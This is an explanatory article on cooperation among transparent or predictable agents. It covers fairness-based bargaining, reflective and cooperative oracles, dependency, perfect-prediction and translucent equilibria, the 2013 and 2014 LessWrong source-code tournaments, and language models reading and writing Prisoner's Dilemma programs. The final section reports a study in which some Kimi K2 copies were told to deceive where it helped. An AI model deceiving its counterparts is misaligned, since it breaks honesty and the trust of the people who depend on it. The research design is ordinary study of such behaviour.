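Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* suggests that a player can lose less by accepting a deal it considers unfair, but only if the opponent also does worse than it would under a deal the player considers fair. Its example has four rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma in which full cooperation gives each player 12 in total and full defection gives each 8. Suppose one player thinks 12 each is fair, but the opponent sincerely thinks the player should get 11 and the opponent 13. Agreeing to this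 would reward the opponent for a self-serving idea of fairness. The player can instead agree to 10 for itself and 11 for the opponent, which leaves the opponent with less than 12 but still gives both more than 8.

The bargaining post in the *Cooperative Oracles* series turns this into a procedure:

1. Each player specifies a *fair set*, the outcomes in which it doesn't consider itself exploited. (It may be quite happy to exploit others.)
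2. Keep only the outcomes that are in every player's fair set.
3. Choose one that is Pareto-optimal among those. If there are several, choose any of them.

Suppose each player has an acceptable response to whatever the others do, and the acceptable responses do not change abruptly as the others' behaviour changes. Kakutani's theorem then guarantees that at least one outcome lies in every fair set, so step 2 does not eliminate every outcome. We can find a Pareto-optimal outcome by keeping the remaining outcomes that are best for the first player, then those among them that are best for the second, and so on.

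In the Prisoner's Dilemma, let Row cooperate with probability p and Column with probability q. If each player objects only to getting less than the other, Row accepts any outcome with p ≤ q, and Column accepts any with q ≤ p. The outcomes both accept are those with p = q, and the best of these is full cooperation.

Now suppose each player thinks that it should cooperate 90% of the time while the other always cooperates. With the standard payoffs, each wants 2.1 for itself and 1.8 for the other, so they can't both get what they want. Each therefore requires the other's payoff to fall at least 0.1 below 1.8 for every unit its own falls below 2.1. If p and q are Row's and Column's probabilities of cooperating, Row accepts outcomes with p ≤ (40q + 23)/70, and Column accepts those with q ≤ (40p + 23)/70. The only Pareto-optimal point in the overlap is p = q = 23/30, so both cooperate about 77%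 of the time and each gets about 1.77.

This is less than the 2 they could have had, but much better than 1. Greed also lowers a player's payoff. A player who demands 2.1 from an opponent that wants an equal split gets 1.77 again, but would have got 2 by asking for an equal split too.

Commenters on Yudkowsky's post debated whether players need to penalise unfair demands. If the two players above dropped their penalty of 0.1 per unit, both would do better, each getting the 1.8 that the other considers fair. But a player's demand would then affect only the other's payoff, so players would lose nothing by making greedy demands.

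The sliding rule can let DefectBot exploit Row. At q = 0 it accepts any p up to 23/70, so the procedure may choose an outcome in which Row cooperates about a third of the time and gets only 0.67. This violates Yudkowsky's principle that a player should fall below the payoff from mutual defection only if its opponent does too. Adding the requirement p ≤ 2q prevents this by keeping Row's payoff at 1 or more, and it does not affect the other results.

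Against CooperateBot, the procedure barely constrains Row. Row can choose any p, and every choice is Pareto-optimal because lowering p helps Row and hurts Column.

The same kind of graded penalty works in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to split $100 and the other accepts or rejects. If the other rejects, both get nothing. Alex Appel (Diffractor) considers a responder who thinks $50 is fair and rejects an offer of x dollars below that with probability (50 − x)/(100 − x). If the proposer offers $40, the responder rejects it one time in six. The proposer then averages $50, the same as from an equal split, and the responder averages $33.33.

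The procedure does not define what a player should consider fair, a question Garrabrant calls "wide open". Later researchers have looked for improvements that don't depend on the answer. In an April 2026 research agenda on conflict between AI systems, the Center on Long-Term Risk studies "safe Pareto improvements", changes to the parties' bargaining strategies that leave everyone better off whatever the original strategies were.

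### From outcomes to oracles

The existence results so far concern lists of probabilities, one for each player's action. A cooperative oracle must also give consistent answers about every program. Garrabrant planned a post proving that such an oracle exists, but stopped the series because a coauthor was writing a formal paper. Some years later, a reader who couldn't find the paper asked about it, and Garrabrant pointed to Appel's work.

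In 2018 Appel announced that there is a reflective oracle whose outcome is almost stratified Pareto-optimal for all programs. The outcome is fully stratified Pareto-optimal for any finite group of programs that ask only about each other. Appel sketched the argument but omitted the full proofs because of their length.

A second theorem applies when finitely many players always halt, ask the oracle only about each other, and respond continuously to each other's probabilities. For each Pareto-optimal point among their consistent outcomes, some cooperative oracle leads to it. When there are several such points, the choice of oracle determines which one the players reach. Suppose two friends want to spend the evening together, but one prefers a film and the other a board game. If each goes where the other is more likely to go, a cooperative oracle ensures that they meet. This works only because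 both consult the same oracle, whereas modal agents with their options in different orders had no such shared device.

Continuity is a restrictive condition. In matching pennies, a player's best reply jumps from heads to tails when the opponent's probability of heads crosses one half, and at exactly one half any mixture is a best reply. A continuous player can only approximate this jump by switching over a narrow range of probabilities around one half.

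Appel tried to drop the condition by attributing the range of acceptable responses to different oracles answering differently at the threshold. Kakutani's theorem requires every mixture of two acceptable responses to be acceptable, but Appel found a program for which this fails. The program's opponent tosses a fair coin, and the program queries the oracle on whether heads has a probability above one half, which the oracle may answer at random. If the answer is no, the program plays move 3. If it is yes, the program repeats the query and plays move 1 after a second yes or move 2 after a no.

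| Oracle's chance of answering yes | Move 1 | Move 2 | Move 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| About 79% | 62.5% | 16.6% | 20.9% |

An equal mixture of the first two rows would have probabilities of 62.5%, 12.5% and 25%. No oracle produces this mixture, because the program plays move 1 that often only if the oracle answers yes about 79% of the time, and then the other two probabilities don't match the mixture.

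### Armstrong's programs

Stuart Armstrong tried to get superrational play from an ordinary reflective oracle by writing programs that make inefficient outcomes inconsistent. Each program queries the oracle for the approximate probabilities of both players' actions, including its own. If a small change by both players would make both better off, the program makes its part of the change with probability ε and otherwise acts as predicted. If there is no such change, it acts as predicted.

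Whenever a joint improvement exists, the program departs from the oracle's prediction, which makes the prediction incorrect. The oracle can therefore correctly predict only Pareto-optimal outcomes, up to a small error. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, these are the outcomes in which at least one player always cooperates. The program therefore has to cooperate against DefectBot and gets nothing.

Armstrong's second version defects if its predicted payoff is clearly below 1. This protects it from DefectBot, and two copies still reach a Pareto-optimal outcome, though their payoffs may be as unequal as 2.5 and 1. Raising the limit from 1 to 2 in the hope of a higher payoff makes mutual defection consistent, because if the oracle predicts it, both programs' predicted payoffs are below 2 and both defect. Armstrong then let each program specify a region of acceptable outcomes, as in the later bargaining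 procedure. Programs whose regions overlap can cooperate, but two very greedy ones both defect.

Small improvements do not always lead to the best outcome. In the stag hunt, two hunters do best by hunting a stag together, but a hunter who tries it alone gets nothing, while hunting hares is safe. If both are hunting hares, a slight shift towards the stag by either or both makes neither better off, so Armstrong's programs can keep hunting hares.

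### Reaching such an outcome without an oracle

Fallenstein and colleagues showed that any method of computing Nash equilibria also yields a reflective oracle's answers to a finite set of queries, provided that the queries refer only to one another and each program makes a limited number of them. *Distributed Cooperation* describes a way for players to reach a Pareto-optimal outcome as well. The idea had circulated at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where several of these models originated.

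The procedure divides the possible outcomes into small cells. Each player ranks the cells by its own payoff at their centres, and in a tie prefers a cell that is better for the others. A player eliminates a cell by adopting a strategy under which it would never play its part in any outcome in that cell. Each round randomly divides the eliminated cells among the players. Each player must keep its assigned cells eliminated and may also eliminate its lowest-ranked remaining cells.

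The Prisoner's Dilemma with only four cells illustrates this. Each player's probability of cooperating is either "high" (at least 50%) or "low" (at most 50%), and the payoffs are calculated at the midpoints of these ranges, 75% and 25%.

| | Column high | Column low |
|---|---|---|
| **Row high** | 1.75, 1.75 | 0.75, 2.25 |
| **Row low** | 2.25, 0.75 | 1.25, 1.25 |

First, each player refuses to play high against low, which eliminates the cell in which the other exploits it. Only high-high and low-low remain. Both players would now like to eliminate low-low, but neither can, because each must play something against low and has already ruled out high.

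Swapping the players' responsibilities in a new draw can solve this, so that each player promises not to exploit the other. Row can then safely play high even against low, which eliminates low-low and leaves only high-high. With smaller cells, the players could get closer to full cooperation.

The process can always continue while at least two cells remain. Given a suitable draw, a player can eliminate its least favourite cell if some other remaining cell requires a different action from that player. If no player could do this, the remaining cells would all require the same actions from everyone, so they would be the same cell. The last cell is Pareto-optimal among the cells, because any cell that improved on it would rank higher for every player and could not have been eliminated before it.

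A commenter found a flaw in using the centres. Suppose the centre of the last cell gives three players 2, 2 and 3, while the centre of another gives them 100, 100 and 2.9999999. The third player slightly prefers the first centre, so neither centre improves on the other, yet the second cell may contain a point worth 100, 100 and 3, which does improve on the first centre. Smaller cells don't reliably prevent this. The reply proposed a weaker goal, an outcome that no alternative improves on by more than a small amount for *every* player.

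The players also need to see each other's strategies and share the random draws. *Infra-Bayesian Haggling* objects to a similar requirement in reflective oracles, that all agents make the same choice from an enormous number of consistent ones. It proposes that agents learn to cooperate by playing repeatedly. Each starts with ambitious hypotheses, such as that it can keep defecting while the other cooperates, and lowers its demands as play refutes them. For two players, the post conjectures that play ends either near a Pareto-optimal outcome or with one player getting only what its safest strategy guarantees. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, similar agents would plausibly settle on mutual cooperation, but if one lowers its demands much faster than the other, mutual defection is more likely.

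## Equilibrium concepts for correlated and transparent players

The agents described so far predict each other by a specific method, such as a proof search, a simulation or an oracle. Game theorists have also studied which outcomes are stable among players whose choices are correlated or who are transparent to each other, without specifying how the players predict each other. The answer depends on what each player thinks the other would have done if the player itself had acted differently.

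### Correlated equilibrium

In 1974 Robert Aumann introduced correlated equilibrium. A mediator draws an outcome at random, using probabilities that both players know, and tells each player only its own action in that outcome. The probabilities form a correlated equilibrium if neither player can gain by disobeying the mediator while the other obeys.

This can help in the game of Chicken. *Dependency Equilibria* (Spohn, 2007) uses a version in which each driver gets 6 if both swerve. If only one swerves, that driver gets 2 and the other gets 7, and if neither swerves both get 0. Suppose that half the time the mediator tells both drivers to swerve, and otherwise it picks one at random to swerve alone. A driver told to go straight knows that the other will swerve, so obeying earns 7 instead of 6. A driver told to swerve knows that the other will swerve with probability 2/3, so obeying and disobeying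 both earn about 4.67 on average. Each driver averages 5.25, compared with 4.67 in the Nash equilibrium where they randomise independently.

Mutual defection is the only correlated equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma, so the mediator cannot help the players cooperate, however strongly it correlates their instructions. Suppose it tells both players to cooperate if a coin lands heads and both to defect if it lands tails. When Row is told to cooperate, it knows that Column has been told the same. But Column's instruction does not depend on what Row does, so Row still gains by defecting.

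### Dependency equilibrium

In a dependency equilibrium, Spohn's alternative, Row evaluates each action by what Column probably does if Row takes that action. Spohn first published the idea in *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situations* (2003), as a way to justify cooperation in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma.

Let P be a joint probability distribution over both players' actions, and let u(a, y) be Row's payoff when Row plays a and Column plays y. For every action a that Row plays with positive probability and every alternative b, the two concepts require:

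- Correlated equilibrium: Σ P(y | a) u(a, y) ≥ Σ P(y | a) u(b, y)
- Dependency equilibrium: Σ P(y | a) u(a, y) ≥ Σ P(y | b) u(b, y)

The sums run over Column's actions, and the same condition applies to Column. The formulas differ by one letter. When Row considers b, it keeps the beliefs that go with a in the first formula but switches to those that go with b in the second.

With the standard payoffs, Row expects 2c from cooperating, where c is the probability that Column cooperates if Row does. It expects 1 + 2d from defecting, where d is the probability that Column cooperates if Row defects. If Row sometimes plays each action, both must be equally good, so c must exceed d by exactly one half. The following probabilities meet this condition:

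| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| **Row defects** | 1/8 | 3/8 |

If Row cooperates, Column cooperates with probability 3/4, which gives Row 2 × 3/4 = 1.5. If Row defects, Column cooperates with probability 1/4, which gives Row 1 + 2 × 1/4 = 1.5. The table is symmetric, so the same holds for Column, and this is a dependency equilibrium. It is not a correlated equilibrium, because a player told to cooperate could defect while the other still cooperated with probability 3/4, and would get 2.5 instead of 1.5.

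In such an equilibrium, a player never takes an action that it expects to be worse than another. The embedded agent of Meulemans and colleagues was not in one, because it gave itself a 50% chance of defecting even though it expected more from cooperating.

### Actions that nobody takes

The definition so far does not cover the case where both players are certain to cooperate. If Row never defects, the probability that Column cooperates given that Row defects is undefined. Spohn's official definition avoids this problem by using a sequence of distributions that converges to the original one and gives every outcome positive probability at each step. The players' actions need to be best only in the limit.

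Suppose both players defect together with a small probability ε, each defects alone with probability ε², and both cooperate the rest of the time. If ε is 0.01, Row expects about 2.00 from cooperating but only 1.02 from defecting, because when Row defects, Column nearly always defects too. As ε shrinks to zero, these expected payoffs approach 2 and 1, so mutual cooperation is a dependency equilibrium.

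Mutual defection is also an equilibrium of this kind. If each player cooperates independently with probability ε, Row expects 2ε from cooperating and 1 + 2ε from defecting, which approach 0 and 1 as ε goes to 0. The outcome in which only Row cooperates doesn't qualify, because it gives Row 0 and defecting earns at least 1 in every possible sequence.

*Dependency Equilibria*, by Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus, gives an essentially equivalent definition without limits. Each player has a main belief and a series of backup beliefs, which apply when the main belief has ruled out what happens. For example, the main belief could be "we both cooperate" and the backup "we both defect". A player with these beliefs expects 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, and so cooperates.

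They use backup beliefs to prove that if an outcome is at least as good for every player as some dependency equilibrium, it is a dependency equilibrium too. The proof uses the new outcome as the main belief and the original equilibrium as the backup. A player who considers a different action then consults the backup belief, under which no action earns more than the original equilibrium did, so no player has a reason to depart from the new outcome. Since every Nash equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium, any outcome that is better for everyone than a Nash equilibrium is also a dependency equilibrium.

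### Too many equilibria

The Prisoner's Dilemma has infinitely many other dependency equilibria. When every outcome has positive probability, each player's two actions must be equally good, which gives one equation per player. Subtracting one equation from the other leaves

(P(C,D) − P(D,C)) × (P(C,C) − P(D,D)) = 0

Either the two players are equally likely to be exploited, or mutual cooperation is exactly as likely as mutual defection. The first case gives equilibria ranging from mutual defection to mutual cooperation. If each player cooperates with probability x, each gets 1 + x on average. In the second case, the two average payoffs add up to 3 but can be unequal. At one extreme, mutual cooperation, mutual defection and Row exploiting Column each have probability 1/3, so Row averages 2 and Column averages 1. The two cases overlap only at the equilibrium in the table, where each player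 averages 1.5.

Portakal and Sturmfels (2022), in *Geometry of Dependency Equilibria*, study the equations requiring that all of each player's actions be equally good, and call the set of solutions the Spohn variety. The dependency equilibria are the part of this set where no probability is negative. For a typical game, the dimension of the set is the number of possible outcomes minus one, minus the total number of actions, plus the number of players. With two players and two actions each, the dimension is 4 − 1 − 4 + 2 = 1, so the set is a curve. With three actions each, it is 9 − 1 − 6 + 2 = 4. By contrast, a typical game has only isolated Nash equilibria. *The GameTheory package for Macaulay2* (2025) provides software that derives the equations for any given game.

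In *Dependency Equilibria*, Portakal and Windisch (2024) extend the geometry to equilibria in which some outcomes have probability zero. They draw the Prisoner's Dilemma as two curves through a pyramid whose corners are the four outcomes. Under their definition, even the outcomes in which one player exploits the other are equilibria, because they allow approximating sequences whose "probabilities" are negative or complex numbers, which Spohn does not. Such numbers are mathematically convenient but have no obvious meaning as beliefs.

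Some equilibria are bad for everyone even under Spohn's definition. Suppose two players get 2 each if both choose High, 1 each if both choose Low, and nothing if they differ. If each is convinced that the other will do the opposite of what they do, each expects 0 from either action. Neither has a reason to change, so this is an equilibrium in which both get nothing. In matching pennies, there is a dependency equilibrium in which Row wins every time, because Column believes that Row's coin will match whichever side Column picks.

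Spohn and colleagues prove that a player never gets less than its safest action guarantees, but that guarantee is 0 in both these games. They suggest that players might choose a Pareto-optimal equilibrium, which would single out mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but they leave open the general problem of choosing among equilibria. Spohn objects that the older symmetry argument, which says that two players in the same situation must act alike, does not rule out mutual defection. Dependency equilibrium doesn't rule it out either, but it has the advantage of also applying when the players' situations differ.

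### Is the dependence causal nonsense?

Spohn had the idea 24 years before the 2007 paper but put it aside because it seemed "of doubtful sense". If Column's action depends on Row's and Row's depends on Column's, the two choices seem to cause each other, yet in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma neither choice affects the other.

The defence starts from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's principle that two correlated events may have a common cause even if neither causes the other. The two prisoners in the original story may have committed crimes together for years. Spohn and colleagues suggest that the prisoners formed their beliefs and desires together over that time, and that the resulting correlation need not end when the police put them in separate cells.

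A causal decision theorist can accept all this and still defect. In causal models, a choice counts as an outside intervention, which cuts the chosen action off from its usual causes. If Row treats its choice this way, the shared past no longer links Row's action to Column's, so Row should hold Column's action fixed, and defecting earns 1 more than cooperating.

Spohn replies that a decision has causes like any other event, namely the agent's own beliefs and desires. Most decision models leave these out because they represent only the situation as the agent views it. Spohn's "reflexive" models also include the agent's view itself. The two players' beliefs and desires can then have a common cause, and each player's action follows from its own beliefs and desires. In Spohn's account, players are free to break this connection and defect, or to maintain it, in which case they can rationally cooperate.

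Spohn applies the same idea to Newcomb's problem, in which an agent may take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it foresaw that the agent would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. Spohn had been a "fervent defender" of taking both boxes since 1978, but came to argue on causal grounds for taking only the opaque one.

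The common cause explains why an outside observer might see correlated choices, but it is less clear that it gives Row a reason to cooperate. Spohn and colleagues have each player compare the states of mind it might have been in, each paired with the state of mind the other player would probably have had. They describe this as asking whether a player is content with its part in a social pattern. But Row can be content to be the kind of player who cooperates with similar players and still notice, when choosing, that defecting would not change Column's mind. Evidential and causal decision theorists have long disagreed about whether that thought is a mistake. Dependency equilibrium gives the evidential side a precise equilibrium concept but doesn't settle the dispute.

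Spohn and colleagues also consider how players could acquire such beliefs. In one model, each player counts how often each pair of actions has occurred, rather than just the other player's actions, and uses the totals to predict the next round. The players' beliefs are not guaranteed to converge, but if they do, they converge to a dependency equilibrium.

Agents who have never been in contact have no shared career of crime, so their common cause would have to lie elsewhere, perhaps in a similar origin. (Treutlein's model of cooperation between distant civilisations, in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), nevertheless uses dependency equilibria.)

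### Perfect prediction in games played in turns

*Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* (Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy, 2014) assumes something stronger than correlation: players know in advance how the game will end, and if any of them were going to choose differently, the others would have foreseen that too. The theory applies to finite games in which players move in turn, see all earlier moves, and are never indifferent between two outcomes.

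Their simplest example has two players, Peter and Mary. Peter can walk away, which ends the game, or trust Mary. If he trusts her, Mary can either repay the trust or exploit it. Adding 1 to each of the payoffs in the paper gives the standard payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma:

| Outcome | Peter | Mary |
|---|---|---|
| Peter walks away | 1 | 1 |
| Peter trusts, Mary repays | 2 | 2 |
| Peter trusts, Mary exploits | 0 | 3 |

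The usual method, backward induction, starts from the last move. If Peter trusts Mary, she gets 3 by exploiting him and 2 by repaying him, so she exploits him. Peter expects this, so he walks away and both get 1.

Fourny and colleagues instead start from the first move and eliminate outcomes that could not happen if everyone foresaw them:

1. Suppose everyone foresees that Mary will exploit Peter. Peter would get 0, so he walks away and gets 1. The prediction has made itself false, so this outcome is impossible.
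2. Two outcomes remain. Walking away gives Peter 1 and trusting Mary now gives him 2, so he trusts her.
3. Mary repays him, because no other outcome remains after Peter trusts her.

They compare the first step to the grandfather paradox, in which a time traveller prevents their own birth. In larger games, they apply two rules at each move. The first eliminates an outcome if the player to move has another move after which every remaining outcome is better for that player than that outcome. Under the second, the player chooses a move if every outcome remaining after it is better for that player than any outcome remaining after the other moves.

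In the take-or-leave game, a referee adds one dollar at a time to a pot, and two players take turns choosing whether to take the pot and end the game or leave it. By backward induction, the first player takes the first dollar. Under perfect prediction, both players in the version Fourny and colleagues analyse leave the pot until the last turn. If the second player were going to take it early, the first would have foreseen this and taken it the turn before.

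Every game of the kind considered has exactly one perfect prediction equilibrium, and it is Pareto-optimal. However, a player can do worse in it than under backward induction.

The argument is hardest to accept from Mary's position. Peter has already trusted her, and nothing she does now can change that, so taking 3 seems better for her. Fourny and colleagues answer that if she were going to take it, Peter would have foreseen it and walked away, and she would not be choosing at all. They do not claim that she affects the past. They hold that, as in Newcomb's problem, people can rationally assume either that a different choice would have been foreseen or that it would not, and they work out what follows if all players make the first assumption and know this of each other. If Peter wrongly expects Mary to reason this way and she uses backward induction instead, he gets 0. The theory also gives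 no guidance after an unexpected move, since it defines no behaviour for positions that it predicts the players will not reach.

### Perfect prediction with simultaneous moves

*Perfect Prediction in Minkowski Spacetime* (2019), by Fourny, extends the idea to games in which players may not see each other's moves, including simultaneous games like the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma. The players again eliminate outcomes in rounds. In each round, they work out the most that each player can guarantee itself from the remaining outcomes, then eliminate every outcome that gives some player less than that player's guarantee.

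In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this takes two rounds:

1. A player who cooperates might get 0, while a player who defects gets at least 1. Each can therefore guarantee itself 1. This eliminates the two outcomes in which one player exploits the other, because the exploited player gets 0.
2. Only mutual cooperation and mutual defection remain. Cooperating now guarantees 2 and defecting 1, so each player can guarantee itself 2. This eliminates mutual defection and leaves mutual cooperation.

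A causal decision theorist will object to the second round because it assumes that if Row switched from defecting to cooperating, Column would switch too. Perfect prediction is supposed to ensure this, since Column would have foreseen Row's different choice. Without the assumption that Column would switch, mutual defection survives the round and Row's guarantee stays at 1.

If no player is indifferent between any two outcomes, at most one outcome survives. As long as two or more remain, some player still has two possible actions. One leads to that player's worst remaining outcome, and the other guarantees something better, so the next round eliminates the worst one. The survivor is also Pareto-optimal. If another outcome were better for everyone, some round must have eliminated it because it gave a player less than that player could guarantee. The survivor gives that player even less, so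 the same round would have eliminated it too.

Sometimes nothing survives. Take again the two friends who want to spend the evening together, where Row prefers a film and Column a board game:

| | Column goes to the film | Column goes to the board game |
|---|---|---|
| **Row goes to the film** | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **Row goes to the board game** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Perfect prediction finds cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma but gives no answer when the players disagree about which of two good outcomes to choose. Suppose two friends, Row and Column, each choose between a film and a board game. If they meet, Row gets 3 at the film and 2 at the board game, and Column gets the reverse. If they miss each other, both get 1 when each went to its own favourite and 0 when each went to the other's. Perfect prediction repeatedly eliminates outcomes that give a player less than it can guarantee itself from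 the outcomes that remain. At first, each can guarantee itself 1 by choosing its own favourite, which eliminates the outcome worth 0 to both. Each can then guarantee itself 2 by choosing the other's favourite, which eliminates the outcome worth 1 to both. Only the outcomes where they meet remain, so each can now guarantee itself 3 by choosing its own favourite. Row's guarantee eliminates meeting at the board game and Column's eliminates meeting at the film, so no outcome is left.

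### Translucent players

In *Game Theory with Translucent Players* (2013), Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass consider players who fall between the opaque players of Nash equilibrium and the fully transparent players of perfect prediction. Each player believes that if it switched to a different action, the others might notice and respond. For example, its facial expression might give the switch away.

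Suppose Row expects Column to cooperate, but thinks that if it switched to defecting, Column would notice with probability t and defect too. Defecting then earns 3 with probability 1 − t and 1 with probability t, for an average of 3 − 2t. Cooperating earns 2, so Row should cooperate if t is at least one half. The threshold is lower when exploiting a cooperator earns less. If it earned 2.1 instead of 3, a 10% chance of being noticed would be enough. Halpern and Pass point out that even a small chance of being noticed can make it reasonable to choose an action that ordinary game theory rules out.

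Valerio Capraro and Halpern use the idea in *Translucent Players* (2014) to explain why people cooperate in social dilemmas, games in which each person gains by defecting but everyone does better if all cooperate. Row may also doubt that Column intends to cooperate. If Row thinks the probability that Column intends to cooperate is β, cooperating earns 2β on average and defecting earns 1 + 2β(1 − t), so cooperating is better only if βt is more than one half. When β is 80%, t must be above 62.5%.

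Formally, each player has beliefs about what the others would do if it changed its action, and these can differ completely from its beliefs about what they will actually do. Each player must believe that the others would still respond rationally. Column's response in the example meets this condition, because defecting is a good reply to a defector. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, since a player who expects the other to defect regardless has nothing to gain by cooperating.

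Nothing in the model determines whether the players' beliefs about being noticed are correct. Two people in the same room have good reason to think that their faces might reveal their intentions. Distant agents leak nothing to each other, so for them t could only be the probability that the other's *prediction* would have been different, and that probability would have to come from some other theory.

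### What each concept assumes about a deviation

The concepts that allow cooperation all assume that if one player had acted differently, the other might have too. Program equilibrium also has this feature, but there the explicit reason is that each program reads the other's source code. The more recent similarity-based equilibrium relies on how alike the players are.

| Concept | If a player acts differently, the other's action... | Does one always exist? | Is it unique? | Result in the Prisoner's Dilemma |
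|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | stays the same | Yes, if players can randomise | Not always | Mutual defection |
| Correlated equilibrium | stays as the mediator instructed | Yes | Not always | Mutual defection |
| Dependency equilibrium | changes as the joint distribution indicates | Yes | No, there are often infinitely many | Mutual cooperation, mutual defection and many mixed cases |
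| Perfect prediction, in turns | would have taken the difference into account, even if it came earlier | Yes, without ties | Yes, without ties | Cooperation, when Peter moves before Mary |
| Perfect prediction, simultaneous | would have taken the difference into account | No | At most one, without ties | Mutual cooperation |
| Translucent equilibrium | may change, if the other notices | Yes, if players may hold any beliefs about being noticed | Not always | Mutual defection, and also mutual cooperation if being noticed is likely enough |

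## Tournaments and computer experiments

In an equilibrium, each program is a best reply to the other. People who enter a tournament have to guess what the other programs will be, and some of those programs will ignore the code they receive or crash while analysing it.

### The 2013 tournament

Alex Mennen, who later extended modal agents to other games, ran a one-shot tournament on LessWrong in 2013. Entrants wrote programs in Scheme, a language in which one program can easily run another. Each program received its opponent's source code and had ten seconds to return C or D, with the standard payoffs. A program that crashed or ran out of time was scored as if it had cooperated, and its opponent was scored as if it had faced a defector. Each of the 21 programs met the other 20 once, so universal cooperation would have given each program 40 points and universal defection 20.

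Mennen's *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* lists Margaret Sy first with 39 points, then rpglover64 with 38 and THE BLACK KNIGHT with 36. All three programs ignored their opponents' code and chose at random. Sy's defected 80% of the time and the other two defected half the time. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, cites this result as a sign that the attempts to analyse opponents had failed badly.

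The ranking depended a lot on luck, however. Three entrants submitted programs that always cooperate, and these identical programs scored 24, 26 and 28. Sy's program would be expected to cooperate in about four of its 20 matches but did so only once. The chance of it cooperating so rarely was about 7%.

A commenter repeated the whole tournament 100 times and published the mean scores, which put the programs in a different order:

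| Entrant | Original score | Mean of 100 reruns | What the program did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinn | 33 | 37.08 | Cooperated with CooperateBots; otherwise waited nine seconds and defected |
| selbram | 34 | 36.15 | In effect, always defected |
| Margaret Sy | 39 | 34.95 | Defected at random, 80% of the time |
| BloodyShrimp | 34 | 34.37 | Mostly copied the opponent's simulated move, with a trick for exploiting other copiers |
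| So8res | 33 | 32.93 | Ran elaborate simulations aimed at other elaborate programs |
| THE BLACK KNIGHT | 36 | 32.48 | Defected at random, half the time |
| rpglover64 | 38 | 32.03 | Defected at random, half the time |

Quinn's nine-second wait sabotaged any opponent that simulated the program twice, because the opponent ran out of time and got 0 instead of 1. This didn't raise Quinn's own score, but lowering a rival's score helps when only the ranking counts. Quinn's program also cooperated with the three CooperateBots, scoring one point less against each than it would have by defecting. But the sample entry in the contest rules cooperated with any program that would cooperate with a CooperateBot, and some entrants used similar tests. Quinn's program could pass such a test and then defect.

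Selbram meant to write a program that copied its opponent's simulated move. The program first checked whether the opponent could reproduce its own code properly, and never cooperated with any opponent.

The three leaders in the rerun therefore defected in most of their matches. This worked because a third of the programs ignored their opponents. Three always cooperated and four played at random, so defecting against them carried no penalty. Several of the more ambitious programs also failed for ordinary reasons. One entrant, nshepperd, started from PrudentBot's two conditions but dropped the one that exploits CooperateBots, expecting other programs to punish that exploitation. The finished program crashed whenever it simulated an opponent that ran other code. Another entrant submitted a program despite noticing before the deadline that it cooperated with DefectBot and defected against itself.

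The rerun provides no evidence that random play was a good strategy, but it doesn't show that reading code was one either. Even the best mean score, 37.08, was lower than what every program would have scored if they had all cooperated.

### The 2014 successor

A second LessWrong tournament, in 2014, had eleven programs and matches of 100 rounds. In each round, a program earned 5 points for defecting against a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating with a defector. Programs could not read each other's code, which ruled out CliqueBot, but they could run their opponent on any history of play they chose. After every program had played every other, the lower-scoring half dropped out and the rest played again. The organiser ran the whole contest 1,000 times.

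In 963 of these runs, CheeseBot, DavidMonRoBot and VeryOpportunisticFarseerBot reached the final stage, cooperated with each other throughout and tied. All three simulated the opponent to find out whether it would punish a defection, cooperated if it would, and otherwise defected. TatForTit won 32 runs by defecting just before the end of its matches. DefectBot never got past the first stage.

A known last round normally undermines cooperation, because nobody can punish a defection in round 100. Simulation allows a program to punish late defections in advance. One entrant described a simple rule that does this:

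1. Defect if either player has ever defected.
2. In round 98, simulate what the opponent would do in rounds 99 and 100 if both players cooperated until then. Defect if it would defect in either.
3. Otherwise cooperate.

An opponent that always cooperates with this program gets 300 points. One that would defect in either of the last two rounds gets at most 294, because the punishment starts in round 98. Two copies of the program cooperate for all 100 rounds, and neither player can gain by submitting a different program.

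The change of format explains much of the difference between the two tournaments. In 2013, points taken from a CooperateBot counted as much as any others, but in 2014 weak programs soon dropped out, so a program could win only by also doing well against other strong programs. The repeated rounds also let programs reciprocate without simulating their opponents. DavidMonRoBot's author thought that plain tit for tat would have done about as well, since only three opponents were worth simulating to exploit.

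### Language models as programmers

Few people in 2013 had the time or skill to write a good program in Scheme, but language models can now read and write such programs. When the models have not been able to see the opponent's strategy, their play in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma has varied widely. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o cooperated in 95% of trials, while o1, which reasons at length before it answers, cooperated in 16%.

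Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner first tested whether models can predict a program's behaviour from its code. They took 239 strategies from a public library for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked models whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers had removed comments and replaced the programs' descriptive names, and 84% of the time when every variable and function had been renamed to a meaningless string. Models were less accurate on programs that use randomness.

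These results come from 2025 models, and stronger ones now exist. The task was also easier than FairBot's. The opponent was a fixed program that reads nothing, so the models never had to predict a program that was predicting them.

In a second experiment, the model Kimi K2 wrote the programs. Two copies played ten matches of ten rounds each. Before each new match, each copy could see the other's program from the previous match and rewrite its own. The researchers told some copies simply to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to deceive where it helped. The games were the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with the same payoffs as the 2014 tournament, and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting coins. A player gains 1 for taking a coin of its own colour and loses 2 when the other player takes one of those coins.

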